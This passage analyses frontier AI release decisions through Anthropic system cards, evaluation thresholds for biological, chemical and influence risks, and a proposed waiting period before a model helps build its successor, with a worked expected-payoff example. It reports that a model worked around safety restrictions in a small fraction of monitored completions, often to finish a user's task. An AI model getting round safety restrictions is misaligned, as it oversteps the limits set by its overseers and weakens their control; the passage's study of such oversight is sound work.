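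For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on the comparison saves testing effort, but any error in the judgment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. Within six weeks, Anthropic had raised its general assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

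That change appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it launched in September with different safeguards. The company drew on automated tests, expert reviewers, outside evaluators and monitoring of internal use. For some tests it also set numerical marks:

| Test | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
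| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All five criteria for all ten pathogens | All five for one pathogen |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Range linked to a manipulation threshold | Within the range |

The test scores alone did not settle the decision. Anthropic classed the influence result as inconclusive because models already score near the top of that test and it uses simulated people as targets. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test, because its automatic grader can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might. In the theory's terms, these tests have a likelihood ratio that is close to 1, or at least unknown.

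The thresholds are qualitative. One is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found this hard to determine, so it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold and added safeguards. A higher threshold is whether the model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it could not, because it had few original ideas and made mistakes that only specialists would catch. Two expert chemistry reviewers rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it zero.

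Anthropic also found that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, often to finish a user's task. A rate just below that would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, so whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm the worst cases could do.

The thresholds can also change. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold's definition as it learns more, but the guarantees of Wald's test and the clinical-trial designs hold only if the results do not influence the boundary. Outsiders cannot easily check whether these updates met that condition.

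### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

A laboratory can use a new model to build its successor before the public sees it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal limit on this practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development but argues for slowing down enough to do it safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

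Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait "as an experiment", according to a passage quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that the wait could grow over time. It is much longer than the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview received before widespread internal use, but it restricts only one kind of use.

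Critics doubt that these waits would slow progress much. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to gain from pacing. Häggström compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near a cliff.

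These criticisms measure how much time a wait would add. Its value for a single decision also depends on what people learn during it. Take the earlier developer who is 92% confident that a system is ready, with the same payoffs of +1 and −9. Suppose that every 60 days of waiting costs a tenth of the gain from a ready system, and that examiners find a fault in an unready one after m days on average, at a steady rate. Waiting t days and then going ahead if no fault has appeared has an expected payoff of

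0.92(1 − t/600) − 0.72e^(−t/m)

| Average time to find a fault | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 days |
| 10 days | 38 days |
| 30 days | 83 days |
| 180 days | 173 days |
| 500 days | No wait |

In this example, a wait of 60 to 90 days is about right if examiners take three to five weeks to find a typical fault, while 14 days is enough only if they take about three days. When faults take well over a year to find, examiners learn too little from waiting to justify the delay, and the developer would do better to improve the tests first. The actual losses from delay and the time needed to find faults are unknown, and a catastrophic loss would justify longer waits.

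Amodei also proposes mandatory testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, which could shorten the time needed to find faults. A fixed wait lasts as long for a model that alarms its testers as for one that does not, although the agency's power to extend the wait would partly correct this. But outsiders can check a date more easily than a judgment about safety. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models but expects contested judgment calls, given the state of the science.

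### What the documents specify

The system cards and the pacing proposal cover some parts of the formal problem in detail and leave others to judgment.

| Part of the problem | Specified | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Public release, limited access or internal use | Which safeguards are enough for wider access |
| Readiness signals | Named tests, some with numerical marks | How reliable each test is and how to combine the results |
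| Belief | Grades such as "low" and "very low" | The probability that each grade stands for |
| Threshold | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Whether the evidence shows that a model has them |
| Payoffs | The main kinds of harm | How the harm compares with the benefits of release |
| Time | A wait of 14 days, or perhaps 60 to 90 | Which models are capable enough to trigger it |

The table omits the budget k because none of these decisions used up one of a fixed number of releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade in November, ten weeks after the last. The thresholds for rationing releases therefore have little direct relevance to such a company. The theory of testing and waiting is more relevant, because expert reviewers are scarce and some releases are hard to reverse.

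The verbal grades make it hard to check a decision against the theory. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a successful release is good, releasing breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000. A company might reasonably call a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 "low", but the first would justify the release and the second would not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the acceptance of risk and deployment decisions among the areas with unresolved problems, so these gaps are not unique to Anthropic.

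Precise numbers help only if the people deciding understand where they came from. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a system card may no longer show that anyone at the company understands the risks well enough, because companies make these decisions under growing time pressure and increasingly use AI to write the supporting documents. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, predict what would follow from it and revise it when challenged. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on anyone.
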